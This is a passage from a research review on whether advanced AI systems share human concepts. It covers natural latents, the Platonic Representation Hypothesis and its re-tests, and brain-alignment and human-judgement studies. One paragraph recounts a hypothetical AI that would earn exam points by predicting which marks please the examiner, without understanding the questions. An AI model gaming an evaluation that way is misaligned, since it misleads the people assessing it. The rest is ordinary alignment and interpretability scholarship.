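*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) makes the idea precise enough to prove theorems about it. A latent is a quantity that an agent does not observe directly but uses to explain what it observes, such as a coin's bias (its probability of landing heads). Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be two parts of the world and $\Lambda$ a latent. Then $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions.

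The first is mediation. Once $\Lambda$ is known, the parts are independent, so learning about one tells you nothing more about the other:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The second is redundancy. Either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, with at most a small uncertainty $\epsilon$:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_1) \le \epsilon, \qquad H(\Lambda \mid X_2) \le \epsilon$$

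Here $H$ is entropy, the average uncertainty that remains, measured in bits.

Suppose a factory makes two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone picks a coin and flips it in two batches of 100. The kind of coin is a natural latent. If you know the kind, the first batch doesn't help you predict the second. And either batch alone reveals the kind, because 100 flips almost always land mostly on the side the coin favors. Temperature is likewise a natural latent for two well-separated regions of a gas.

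Many pairs of related things have no natural latent. For example, shared genes and upbringing explain much of the correlation between a father's height and his son's, but nobody can infer those causes from either height alone, so they fail the redundancy condition.

Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition used to require only that the latent could be recovered when any one part was missing. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* notes the change to a stricter condition, under which each part must suffice by itself. With 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, any 999 give nearly the same estimate of the die's bias as all 1,000, but a single roll gives hardly any information about it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore treat the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other. With only two parts, the old and new conditions are the same.

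This grouping also answers a reader's objection to *Natural Latents: The Math*, a 2023 post. Many differences between men and women are statistical, so nobody could infer them from meeting one man and one woman. The reader worried that redundancy therefore allows only universal generalisations. But if each part contains a thousand men and a thousand women, even a modest average difference will show up in both parts. The confirmed differences between men's and women's retinas are of this kind, and ophthalmologists, who examine one patient at a time, had little chance of noticing them. Whether a concept is natural thus depends on how one divides the world into parts.

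### What the theorem guarantees

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each has a latent that satisfies mediation, but the two latents may be completely different. The theorem is that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. When the conditions hold only approximately, the uncertainty about her latent given his is limited too:

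$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

The first error is how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation, and the second is how far Alice's falls short of redundancy.

The two parts are independent given Bob's latent, so his latent must contain all the information they share. Alice can work out her latent from either part alone, so her latent is part of that shared information. Bob's latent must therefore contain Alice's.

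In the factory example, Bob might never have thought about kinds of coin and might just use a record of the first batch to predict the second. That record satisfies mediation because someone who already has the first batch learns nothing new about it from the second. Alice can still find her concept in Bob's by counting the heads in his record. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either batch as his latent, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if each batch alone determines her latent.

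If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, and Alice and Bob have the same concept in different notation.

Wentworth and Lorell also work through an example with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The two batches nearly always have the same majority, so knowing the second leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within about 0.03 of one half. The theorem guarantees that someone who thinks only in terms of the exact bias can predict Carol's majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty on average.

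Translation in the other direction fails, because you can't work out from "mostly heads" whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9. The majority isn't a natural latent either, since two batches from the same coin share more than a majority. Approximate natural latents involve a compromise between detail and reliability. Sorting biases into ten equal bands captures more of what the batches share, but the two batches then give different answers more often. The uncertainty is about 0.4 bits, by a rough extension of the same calculation.

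### From shared concepts to better use

The argument from natural abstraction to the better-use view needs several premises:

1. Most of the information that is useful for a task passes through a limited set of natural summaries.
2. People already have those summaries.
3. A superhuman system learns them too.
4. Distinctions outside the set add little to its performance.
5. Therefore its lead over people comes mainly from using the shared set better.

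The theorem assumes that the two agents already agree in their predictions, so it supports the claim that the system learns our summaries less directly than it seems to. A superhuman system's advantage consists of the things it predicts better than people do. Poplin's network, for example, could tell a person's sex from a retina, while ophthalmologists without special training could only guess. The two did not make the same predictions, so the theorem does not apply. It may apply to what both can predict, such as where the blood vessels run, but the network has no advantage there to explain.

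The theorem still holds when mediation and redundancy fail slightly, but it can fail when predictions differ slightly. A related version, based on the lengths of computer programs instead of probabilities, is more tolerant of such differences. If someone extended that tolerance to the general case, a machine's concepts would have to roughly match ours wherever people predict almost as well as it does, though this guarantee would weaken as the machine's lead grew.

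Because of the same assumption, the theorem doesn't settle Goodman's puzzle about "grue". It applies only to people who already expect the same patterns to continue. Someone who expects emeralds found after 2050 to be blue doesn't share our expectations, so the theorem gives no reason to think her concepts translate into ours.

A guaranteed translation may also be too hard for anyone to carry out. The product of two large primes completely determines the primes, so in Wentworth and Lorell's terms the uncertainty about them is zero. But in practice, nobody can recover well-chosen primes from a 600-digit product. The theorem, like Beth's, shows that a definition exists but doesn't limit how long it is or how much work it takes to apply. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge a related gap in that two agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which latents.

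### Natural concepts that people do not have

People do not always have the natural summaries already. Temperature is Wentworth and Lorell's standard example of a natural latent, but chemists and doctors did not clearly distinguish it from heat until the eighteenth century. People also lived among radio waves for most of their history without a concept of them. If a machine had discovered either concept first, it would have been both natural and new to people. The natural abstraction hypothesis is therefore compatible with the new-concept view, as long as people could eventually have found the new concepts.

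*The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (McDougall, 2021) sets out the hypothesis's implications and the evidence for it. In a comment on it, Wentworth gave the example of people from a tropical island who have never seen snow. They have no concept of it, but would immediately recognise it as a distinct thing if someone took them to a snowy place. He expected that people would likewise be able to use most of an AI's unfamiliar concepts, at least until AI systems run on such enormous hardware that some of their abstractions cannot fit in a human brain.

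Snow is an easy case because the islanders only have to look at it. McDougall considered a harder case, quantum mechanics, and concluded that AI systems will certainly be able to form concepts in that field that people cannot interpret without help. These opinions may be compatible, since physicists did learn quantum mechanics, with years of study and a lot of equipment. But "capable of using" covers both concepts that people can learn at a glance and concepts that take a doctorate, and how much is lost by restricting an AI system to human concepts depends heavily on where its concepts fall in that range.

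A later claim of Wentworth's is easier to test. In *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, he argues that the types of structure that arise naturally in a flowing liquid should be among those that human language already needs, such as the types behind nouns, verbs, adjectives and short phrases. Finding a natural structure in fluids that fits none of these types would disprove at least one version of the hypothesis, one he thinks is probably true. So far as the claim holds up, it supports the idea that people can learn a machine's concepts, but not that they already have them.

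### What lies outside the shared concepts

A machine could have every human concept and still have others of its own. Those others could explain why it outperforms people, even if the shared concepts matter more to its overall performance. Suppose that people and a machine both get 95% of cases right with the concepts they share, and the machine gets another 2% right with a concept of its own. Its whole advantage then comes from that one concept, although the shared concepts account for nearly all of its success.

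The other distinctions can add more when small details continue to affect the outcome. Collisions in a gas erase such details, but they persist in chess because each position follows exactly from the last. The queen sacrifice that one of the grandmasters studied worked only because a single black pawn had moved, so a summary that left out the pawn would have got the result wrong. Chess players still need summaries because they cannot calculate everything, even though the details matter. A system with more computing power can usefully keep distinctions that would only burden a person.

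Games therefore fit the physical version of the hypothesis poorly, although they provide much of the best evidence on superhuman performance. Medicine is an intermediate case. Many details of an X-ray are noise, but the pain study found information in knee X-rays that the standard grade leaves out.

### Whether abstractions belong to the world or to the observer

*Abstractions are not Natural* (2024) argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar. They need similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and honeybees recognise a dance indicating distant nectar that people took years of study to understand. The essay also argues that if the natural abstraction hypothesis requires enough of these similarities, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems form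 identical concepts.

Its clearest example is a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels. The player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. One scoring rule rewards black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can store a separate instruction for each pixel and play perfectly without any concepts. A program that has to be short will group the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half". If the rule instead rewards white pixels around the rim and black ones in the central four-by-four square, a short program will need "rim" and "centre", even though the grid, controls and length limit are the same.

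A defender of the hypothesis replied in the comments that systems don't need similar goals and constraints to converge on the same concepts, as long as their goals require general ability. He wrote that finding capable systems with different goals that did not converge would be one of the clearest ways to refute the hypothesis. As an example of convergence, people cannot see infrared light or radio waves, but came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. In his view, a system that avoids natural abstractions must either simulate everything in detail, which takes an enormous amount of computing, or use bad abstractions and make mistakes.

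The pixel game doesn't really undermine that reply, because its starting grid is random. No pixel carries information about any other, so a natural latent would have nothing to summarise, and the scoring rule is the only reason to group pixels one way or another. Another commenter pointed out that if players with the two scoring rules shared a board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves. Still, the example applies to systems with narrow goals, which many superhuman systems have. A Go program doesn't need to learn most of what people know about the world, and it can play well without any human concept that rarely decides a game, as KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups showed.

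Differences between human cultures raise a similar problem. McDougall describes Polynesian sailors whose concepts of navigation were so unlike those of modern sailors that each group would struggle to understand the other's. If people with nearly identical brains can form such different concepts for navigating the same ocean, machines' concepts might differ even more. McDougall responds by distinguishing two versions of the hypothesis. In the first, there is a single best set of abstractions. In the second, different minds choose different abstractions from a limited menu of useful ones. The sailors are evidence against only the first version. But the second gives the better-use view much less support, because a machine could owe its success to abstractions that people never chose.

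Equally good predictions can come from different concepts, which is a more general reason to doubt that good prediction leads to shared ones. Wentworth and Lorell trace this problem to Quine. For example, one can calculate a planet's orbit from forces, or get the same orbit from a principle that picks out one path from all the possible ones without using forces. This challenges the intuition that reality has natural joints and that any sufficiently capable intelligence will find them under the pressure to predict. *An Ontology of Representations* calls this intuition "seductive" and describes it as common to Wentworth's hypothesis and similar ideas in AI research. Natural latents are a partial answer, since they identify some quantities that every adequate explanation must contain. They don't show that the rest of those explanations will be alike, or that most useful concepts are natural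 latents.

### Convergence as in evolution

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, published in May 2026, offers a weaker alternative, that minds converge on similar concepts when they face similar pressures in similar surroundings. This convergence may also depend on features the minds happen to share. In the same way, sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs evolved similar shapes from very different ancestors because they all had to swim fast. Squid and octopuses hunt in the same seas but lack that shape because they have no backbone.

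*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* uses image classifiers as its main example. Ordinary classifiers agree with people about normal photographs, but they can label an adversarial image of an apple a toaster. Stanislav Fort and colleagues trained classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and required consistent answers across them. These classifiers were much harder to fool, and the changes that did fool them made sense to people. When an image of a cloud was altered so that the classifier would see a mountain, the cloud gained a dark outline and its white became snow. Photographs contained enough information to learn a human-like concept of a mountain, but the networks learned it only when their design made them compare resolutions.

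One commenter doubted that the weaker hypothesis is very different from Wentworth's. If minds converge whenever they share the pressures to predict well and to save time and memory, almost all minds should converge, because practically all of them share those pressures. If convergence requires them to share more, the hypothesis is much less interesting. The classifier example suggests that it sometimes does, since ordinary classifiers were also under pressure to predict well but learned something that only resembled the human concept.

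This matters for superhuman systems because they outperform us by working under different conditions, with more memory, more practice and often a narrower goal. If minds come to share concepts only under similar pressures, then finding our concepts in systems at about human level is weak evidence that far more capable systems will have them too. If natural abstractions are features of the world itself, the agreement should continue further as systems improve. Measuring how similar networks are can show that they converge, but it cannot show which explanation is right unless the networks differ greatly in design, data and purpose.

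### Wentworth and Yudkowsky

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) tries to trace most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky about AI to a single belief. His best guess is that Yudkowsky basically rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. If Wentworth drops the hypothesis from his own views, he reaches conclusions much like Yudkowsky's, including that a 99% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable. He gives Yudkowsky about a 10–20% chance of being right. If Yudkowsky is right, Wentworth thinks it may still be possible to express human concepts inside an AI system, but the translation would probably be very long, so people would need great precision to get it right.

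In the comments, Wentworth illustrates the possibility with an AI system that models the whole world directly in terms of quantum fields, which modern physics treats as more fundamental than particles. Its simulations contain people, apples and companies as patterns in the fields, but the system never reasons with those concepts. One commenter objected that it could surely translate into them when it had to, such as in a physics exam. Wentworth replied that it wouldn't need to understand the questions, because it could predict which marks on the paper would lead the examiner to award points. He was partly playing devil's advocate, and said his own best guess was the same as the commenter's.

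Quantum field theory is a human theory, so the system in this example, which uses it to simulate an examiner, would be applying a concept physicists already have, on a scale they could never manage. By the definitions used here, that counts as better use rather than a new concept. Yet nobody could follow the system's reasoning, because a description of an examiner in terms of quantum fields would be unimaginably long. A system could therefore be impossible to check even if it used only familiar concepts.

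Such a system would also need far more computing power than anyone could build. Physicists face the same limit, so they use the theory of fluids for water because calculating its behavior from quantum fields isn't feasible. The philosopher David Wallace observes that their account of what exists is very different at different levels, with fields at one, particles at another and continuous matter at a third. Any machine with limited resources has the same reason to use a concept like "fluid", and probably one like "apple".

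Yudkowsky answered Wentworth's post the next day with a more moderate position than his earlier description of AI as "utterly alien". He expected some noticeable overlap between an AI system's concepts and ours where the concepts only serve to predict the natural world, and he wouldn't be surprised to find that the system had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap in concepts about actions and the uses of things, and least in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". An AI system might have no general notion of effort and might instead sort problems by which of seven methods solves them. He also suspected that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether developers can reliably aim an AI system at any goal they choose. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to achieve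 it either.

Yudkowsky's distinction applies to games too. Chess players call a position "hard to play" when a person is likely to go wrong in it, and a program that calculates differently would be likely to go wrong in different positions. If he is right, the unfamiliar concepts in a superhuman system should be concentrated more in the parts that choose actions than in the parts that represent the situation. AlphaZero's network loosely fits this prediction. Researchers can detect many human concepts in the network by its middle layers, and most of the unexplained patterns are in the later layers, closer to its choice of move.

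## Whether capable systems converge with each other and with people

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, neural networks should become more like each other and more like people as they improve. Only the second prediction bears directly on human concepts, because networks could converge on something people don't share. Several top Go programs, for example, misjudge ring-shaped groups in the same way, a mistake amateurs don't make. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) states the assumption that connects the two predictions, which is that brains also have the common representation networks are pushed towards.

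### Comparing lists of neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that networks with different designs, training objectives and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, the shadows are the photographs and text from which networks learn.

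The features of two networks can't be compared one by one, because the fifth feature of one has no connection with the fifth feature of the other. Huh and colleagues instead compared which items each network treats as similar. They gave both networks the same $n$ items and listed, for each item $i$, the $k$ items with the closest features. If $N_k^A(i)$ and $N_k^B(i)$ are the two networks' lists, the score is the average share of entries they have in common:

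$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k^A(i)\cap N_k^B(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose two networks process four animals:

| Animal | Network A, nearest first | Network B, nearest first |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | wolf, cat, tiger | cat, wolf, tiger |
| Wolf | dog, tiger, cat | tiger, dog, cat |
| Cat | tiger, dog, wolf | dog, tiger, wolf |
| Tiger | cat, wolf, dog | wolf, cat, dog |

With $k = 1$ the lists never match, so the overlap is 0. With $k = 2$ they always match, so the overlap is 1, although unrelated networks would average $k/(n-1)$, or 0.67. Both networks use the same two concepts, family and tameness, but A gives more weight to family and B to tameness. Networks with the same concepts can therefore get a low score because they weight them differently.

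Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks and found that those that did well on more tasks were more alike. They also gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to image networks and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more the ten nearest neighbours it gave each caption matched those the image networks gave the corresponding picture. The overlap reached only 0.16, or fewer than two neighbours in ten, though this is far above the chance level of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining mismatch was noise or a real difference.

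They expected convergence partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and partly because larger networks are better at finding the best solution and tend to prefer simple ones. They also derived it mathematically for an idealised world. Some networks learn which observations tend to occur together. In the best solution to that task, the similarity of observations $a$ and $b$ equals, up to a constant,

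$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

If $a$ and $b$ each appear in 10% of scenes, they would appear together in 1% by chance. If they appear together in 4%, $K$ is $\log 4$. When every event has exactly one picture and one caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures and captions, so both kinds of network arrive at the same similarities. Real captions leave out most of a picture, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the derivation doesn't strictly apply to them. In their tests, though, more detailed captions raised the overlap.

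### What the re-tests found

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that large networks can appear similar by chance. Some similarity measures give unrelated networks a positive score, which rises with the number of features per layer. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks are more likely to get a high score by chance.

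To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times. They counted only the part of the real score $s$ above a threshold $\tau$ that 95% of the shuffled scores did not exceed:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

The correction turns a score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 into 0.125. It greatly weakened the trend for measures that compare all the similarities at once. For one of these, CKA, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the overlap of neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

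In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that this agreement isn't limited to close neighbours. They connected all the items in each network with the shortest possible set of links, and compared which links the networks shared. This agreement also rose with network size. When they more than halved the credit for any link whose relative length differed by 10% between networks, the score fell to 35% of its previous value, and the rise with size became weaker.

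Both papers used the same 1,024 pictures as Huh and colleagues. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) consider this far too few in *Back into Plato's Cave*. A small collection may contain only one other car, so it will be a car's nearest neighbour in any two networks. With millions of pictures, the nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose for an image network, but a caption about the same model of car for a language model. Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between the two networks' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of image networks and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

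When Koepke and colleagues lengthened the lists as the collection grew, keeping them at 1% of its size, the overlap between image and language networks stayed stable. These networks therefore share broad categories but differ in which finer similarities they capture. Missing detail in the captions explains only part of this difference, because agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100–250 words.

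The link between ability and overlap has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones stronger than any in the original study. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the original trend line predicted the recent models' overlap less accurately than guessing their average would have. On two tests closer to plain text prediction, the trend partly continued.

Networks trained on the same kind of data are very similar, while image and language networks are only roughly similar. Even strong agreement wouldn't show that two networks detect the same thing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to what philosophers call the disjunction problem. A feature that is active for both horses and cows seen in the dark might represent "horse" and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "horse or cow in the dark". Measures based on covariation cannot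 distinguish these two cases.

### Better classifiers and the visual cortex

Huh and colleagues also wrote that networks are becoming more like brains. To test this, researchers show the same pictures to a network and to an animal or person, then fit a weighted sum of the network's features to the recorded brain activity. The better this sum predicts brain activity for new pictures, the more similar to the brain they consider the network. For years, networks that were better at recognising objects also better predicted activity in the inferotemporal cortex, which monkeys and people use to recognise objects.

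Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex*, found that the earlier link between a network's accuracy and how well it predicts neurons had reversed. They compared 135 networks with recordings from two monkeys. The networks that were most accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, predicted the neurons less well than some less accurate ones. One network with 84.9% accuracy predicted them no better than another with 74.3%. Each monkey saw only 14 pictures, shown in many positions, but three larger sets of recordings showed the same pattern.

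Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, place the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet. They also tested hundreds of networks on a version of ImageNet with a human baseline that took five people a year to produce. Of these, 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, released in 2023, predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons only as well as a small network from 2019.

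The 2025 paper also compared the parts of pictures that networks and people use to identify objects. Players of an online game had marked the parts of each picture that they thought identified the object. The network that best matched these marks accounted for about half of the variation in them, and more accurate networks matched them much less well. Some relied on backgrounds and watermarks. Like DNA fragment length in the Alzheimer's study, a watermark is a familiar property that people hadn't been using for the task. So although Linsley and colleagues call many of the new strategies inscrutable, the drift away from human vision is only weak evidence of unfamiliar concepts.

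Other studies disagree about whether similarity to brains is falling, level or still rising:

| Study | Networks | Compared with | Result as networks improve or grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues, 2023 | 135 existing image networks | Monkey neurons | Falls among the most accurate |
| Gokce and Schrimpf | Over 600, trained for the study | Primate neurons and behaviour | Neurons level off; behaviour keeps rising |
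| Raugel and colleagues | 8 of one design | Human brain recordings | Rises slightly |
| *Alignment between Brains and AI* | 594 image and 36 language networks | Brain recordings | Rises |

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained their networks under controlled conditions, so differences in training methods are less likely to distort the result. Their fitted curve for similarity to neurons levels off at 0.48 on a scale where 1 is the best possible score. They measured similarity in behaviour by comparing which objects networks and primates mix up. The difference in behaviour shrinks with computing power $C$ as $1.4\,C^{-0.06}$, so it should eventually disappear, but halving it takes $2^{1/0.06}$, or about 100,000, times as much computing power.

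In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) compared vision models with brain scans of eight people who had each seen 10,000 pictures, and with faster recordings from four others. A network with 21 million parameters had an average correlation of 0.096 with the scans, and one about 50 times larger had 0.107, a statistically reliable but tiny increase. These averages include many parts of the brain that do little to process pictures. In the best-predicted spot, the correlation was about 0.45.

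*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.53 between image networks' accuracy and their similarity to brains. The relationship was also positive for language models, although models with similar performance could differ considerably in how brain-like they were. An overall correlation can hide a decline among the very best networks, so this result doesn't directly contradict Linsley and colleagues. The safest reading is that networks become more brain-like as they go from poor to good, but that further improvement adds little and may reverse some of the gain.

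### Training networks on human judgements

People's judgements are more direct evidence about their concepts than their neural activity is. In a common test, a person sees three pictures and picks the odd one out. For a network, the odd one out is the picture left over after pairing the two with the most similar representations.

*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) found that image networks can be surprisingly poor at this when the pictures show very different things. One network placed lizards near plants and fruit of similar colour and texture instead of near other animals. To correct such mistakes, the researchers adjusted one network to imitate a set of human choices, used it to generate many artificial judgements, and trained other networks on those. The table shows how often networks chose the same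 picture as most people did. Guessing would give 33%.

| What the three pictures show | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadly different things | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Things in the same category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The trained networks could match the majority more often than people matched each other, presumably because the model they learned from left out individual mistakes, as Goldberg's copies of psychologists had. The networks also became uncertain about the comparisons that took people longest. Two versions of Google's Gemini, which handle text and pictures, did about as well as the better untrained image networks, so learning from text alone had not produced human-like similarities.

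The extra training usually improved performance too. In tests on ten collections of pictures, with only one labelled example of each kind, the networks' accuracy rose in 32 of 40 cases. On photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them, it rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Linsley and colleagues' 2023 study had a similar result with a different method. They trained six networks to rely on the parts of pictures that people had marked. These networks predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons better than any of the others, without the usual conflict between accuracy and similarity to the brain.

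A network can become more human-like and more capable at once, which is encouraging for anyone worried that restricting AI systems to human concepts would make them perform worse. But the training changed how networks organise the features they detect, without removing the features that people lack, so these experiments don't measure how much performance a strict restriction would sacrifice. They also used tasks such as recognising pets and flowers, where human categories define the right answer. In a task like predicting pain from a knee X-ray, training on human judgements might make a network less sensitive to the useful signal.

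### How much of the similarity comes from people

Networks may resemble people because people produced their training data. Language models learn from human writing, and many image networks learn from human labels. Even unlabelled photographs mostly show things that people thought worth photographing, at a human scale and usually upright. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to imitate human abilities, so they may keep human-like designs and abandon others.

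Learning from the same human source can also make networks resemble each other. In Muttenthaler and colleagues' study, networks trained for different goals organised pictures quite differently before the extra training. Afterwards they were much more alike, because all of them had learned from the same model of human judgement. Agreement among language models trained on much of the same internet text could arise in the same way.

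To test the influence of training data, Raugel and colleagues trained three networks of the same design, without labels, on 10 million images each: ordinary photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like during training, which suggests that some basic visual features are useful for almost any kind of image. But the network trained on ordinary photographs became the most brain-like, and its advantage extended from the first visual area of the cortex to regions at the front of the brain. In a more extreme case, Gokce and Schrimpf found that training on handwritten digits made networks hardly more brain-like.

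For colour, the similarity doesn't seem to come from human language. Huh and colleagues arranged colours by how often they occur close together in photographs, and got roughly the same layout as human colour perception. Text gives a similar layout. But engineers design cameras to record the colours that human eyes can distinguish, so photographs aren't fully independent of human perception. A system that learned from ultraviolet images might arrange flowers more like a bee does.

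### Human labels and small differences

Most of these tests also only cover performance up to about the level people have already reached. The four superhuman networks in the 2025 comparison are a partial exception, but ImageNet's correct answers are labels that people agreed on. As with the arthritis grades for knees, a network can score well without detecting anything that people miss. Similarity on such a task is weak evidence about what happens when a system detects something that no person has labelled.

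High overall similarity can also hide an important difference. Suppose a network describes X-rays with 50 independent features that people share and one that they lack, and all 51 vary equally. The squared distances between X-rays, computed with and without the extra feature, would still correlate at 0.99. But that feature, like the marker in the earlier medical example, could account for the network's whole lead over doctors who apply what they know without error. Real measures can be even less sensitive. In Koepke and colleagues' comparison of image and language networks, three directions accounted for 80% of the weight in CKA.

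Adversarial images show that such differences exist even for everyday concepts. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* points out that the problem also arises without deliberate attacks. If researchers search for the image that a classifier rates as most like an apple, the result differs from what people would call an apple. Similarity tests use ordinary photographs, so they miss differences that appear only in extreme examples of a concept. Strong systems run a similar search when they look for the best move or plan.

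Low similarity is just as hard to interpret. Koepke and colleagues cite studies in which networks behaved alike although their internal representations did not match. The four-animal example also shows how different weights alone can lower the similarity between two networks with the same concepts. Researchers therefore can't use similarity scores to decide between the new-concept and better-use views unless they also find out which features cause the difference and how much performance depends on them.

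### What a fair test would need

A fair test would use systems that, like AlphaZero, learned without human data and progressed from below human level to far above it. Researchers could train several such programs with very different designs and save copies of each at many strengths. They could then show the copies and a group of grandmasters the same sets of three chess positions and ask which position in each set is the odd one out. The grandmasters' agreement with each other would show how high agreement could reasonably go. The sets should include some positions in which a small detail decides the game, because random positions would mostly test coarse similarities.

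If the programs became more like grandmasters up to human level and stayed that way beyond it, that would support the better-use view. If the strongest programs became less like grandmasters but more like each other, the most likely explanation would be that they had learned concepts that suit the game but that people haven't found. That would support the natural abstraction hypothesis and the new-concept view. If the programs also became less like each other, their concepts would seem to depend on their design. In the last two cases, researchers would still have to check how much weaker each program became without the unshared features.

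The results might not apply to general-purpose systems. Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that must do many tasks well, and expect that specialised ones may find effective shortcuts that are mostly unrelated to the rest of the world. General systems are much harder to test this way because all large bodies of text ultimately come from people. The nearest substitute would be to train general systems on raw measurements, such as satellite images, weather records and protein structures, and have them predict physical outcomes instead of human labels, though people also chose the instruments used to take those measurements.
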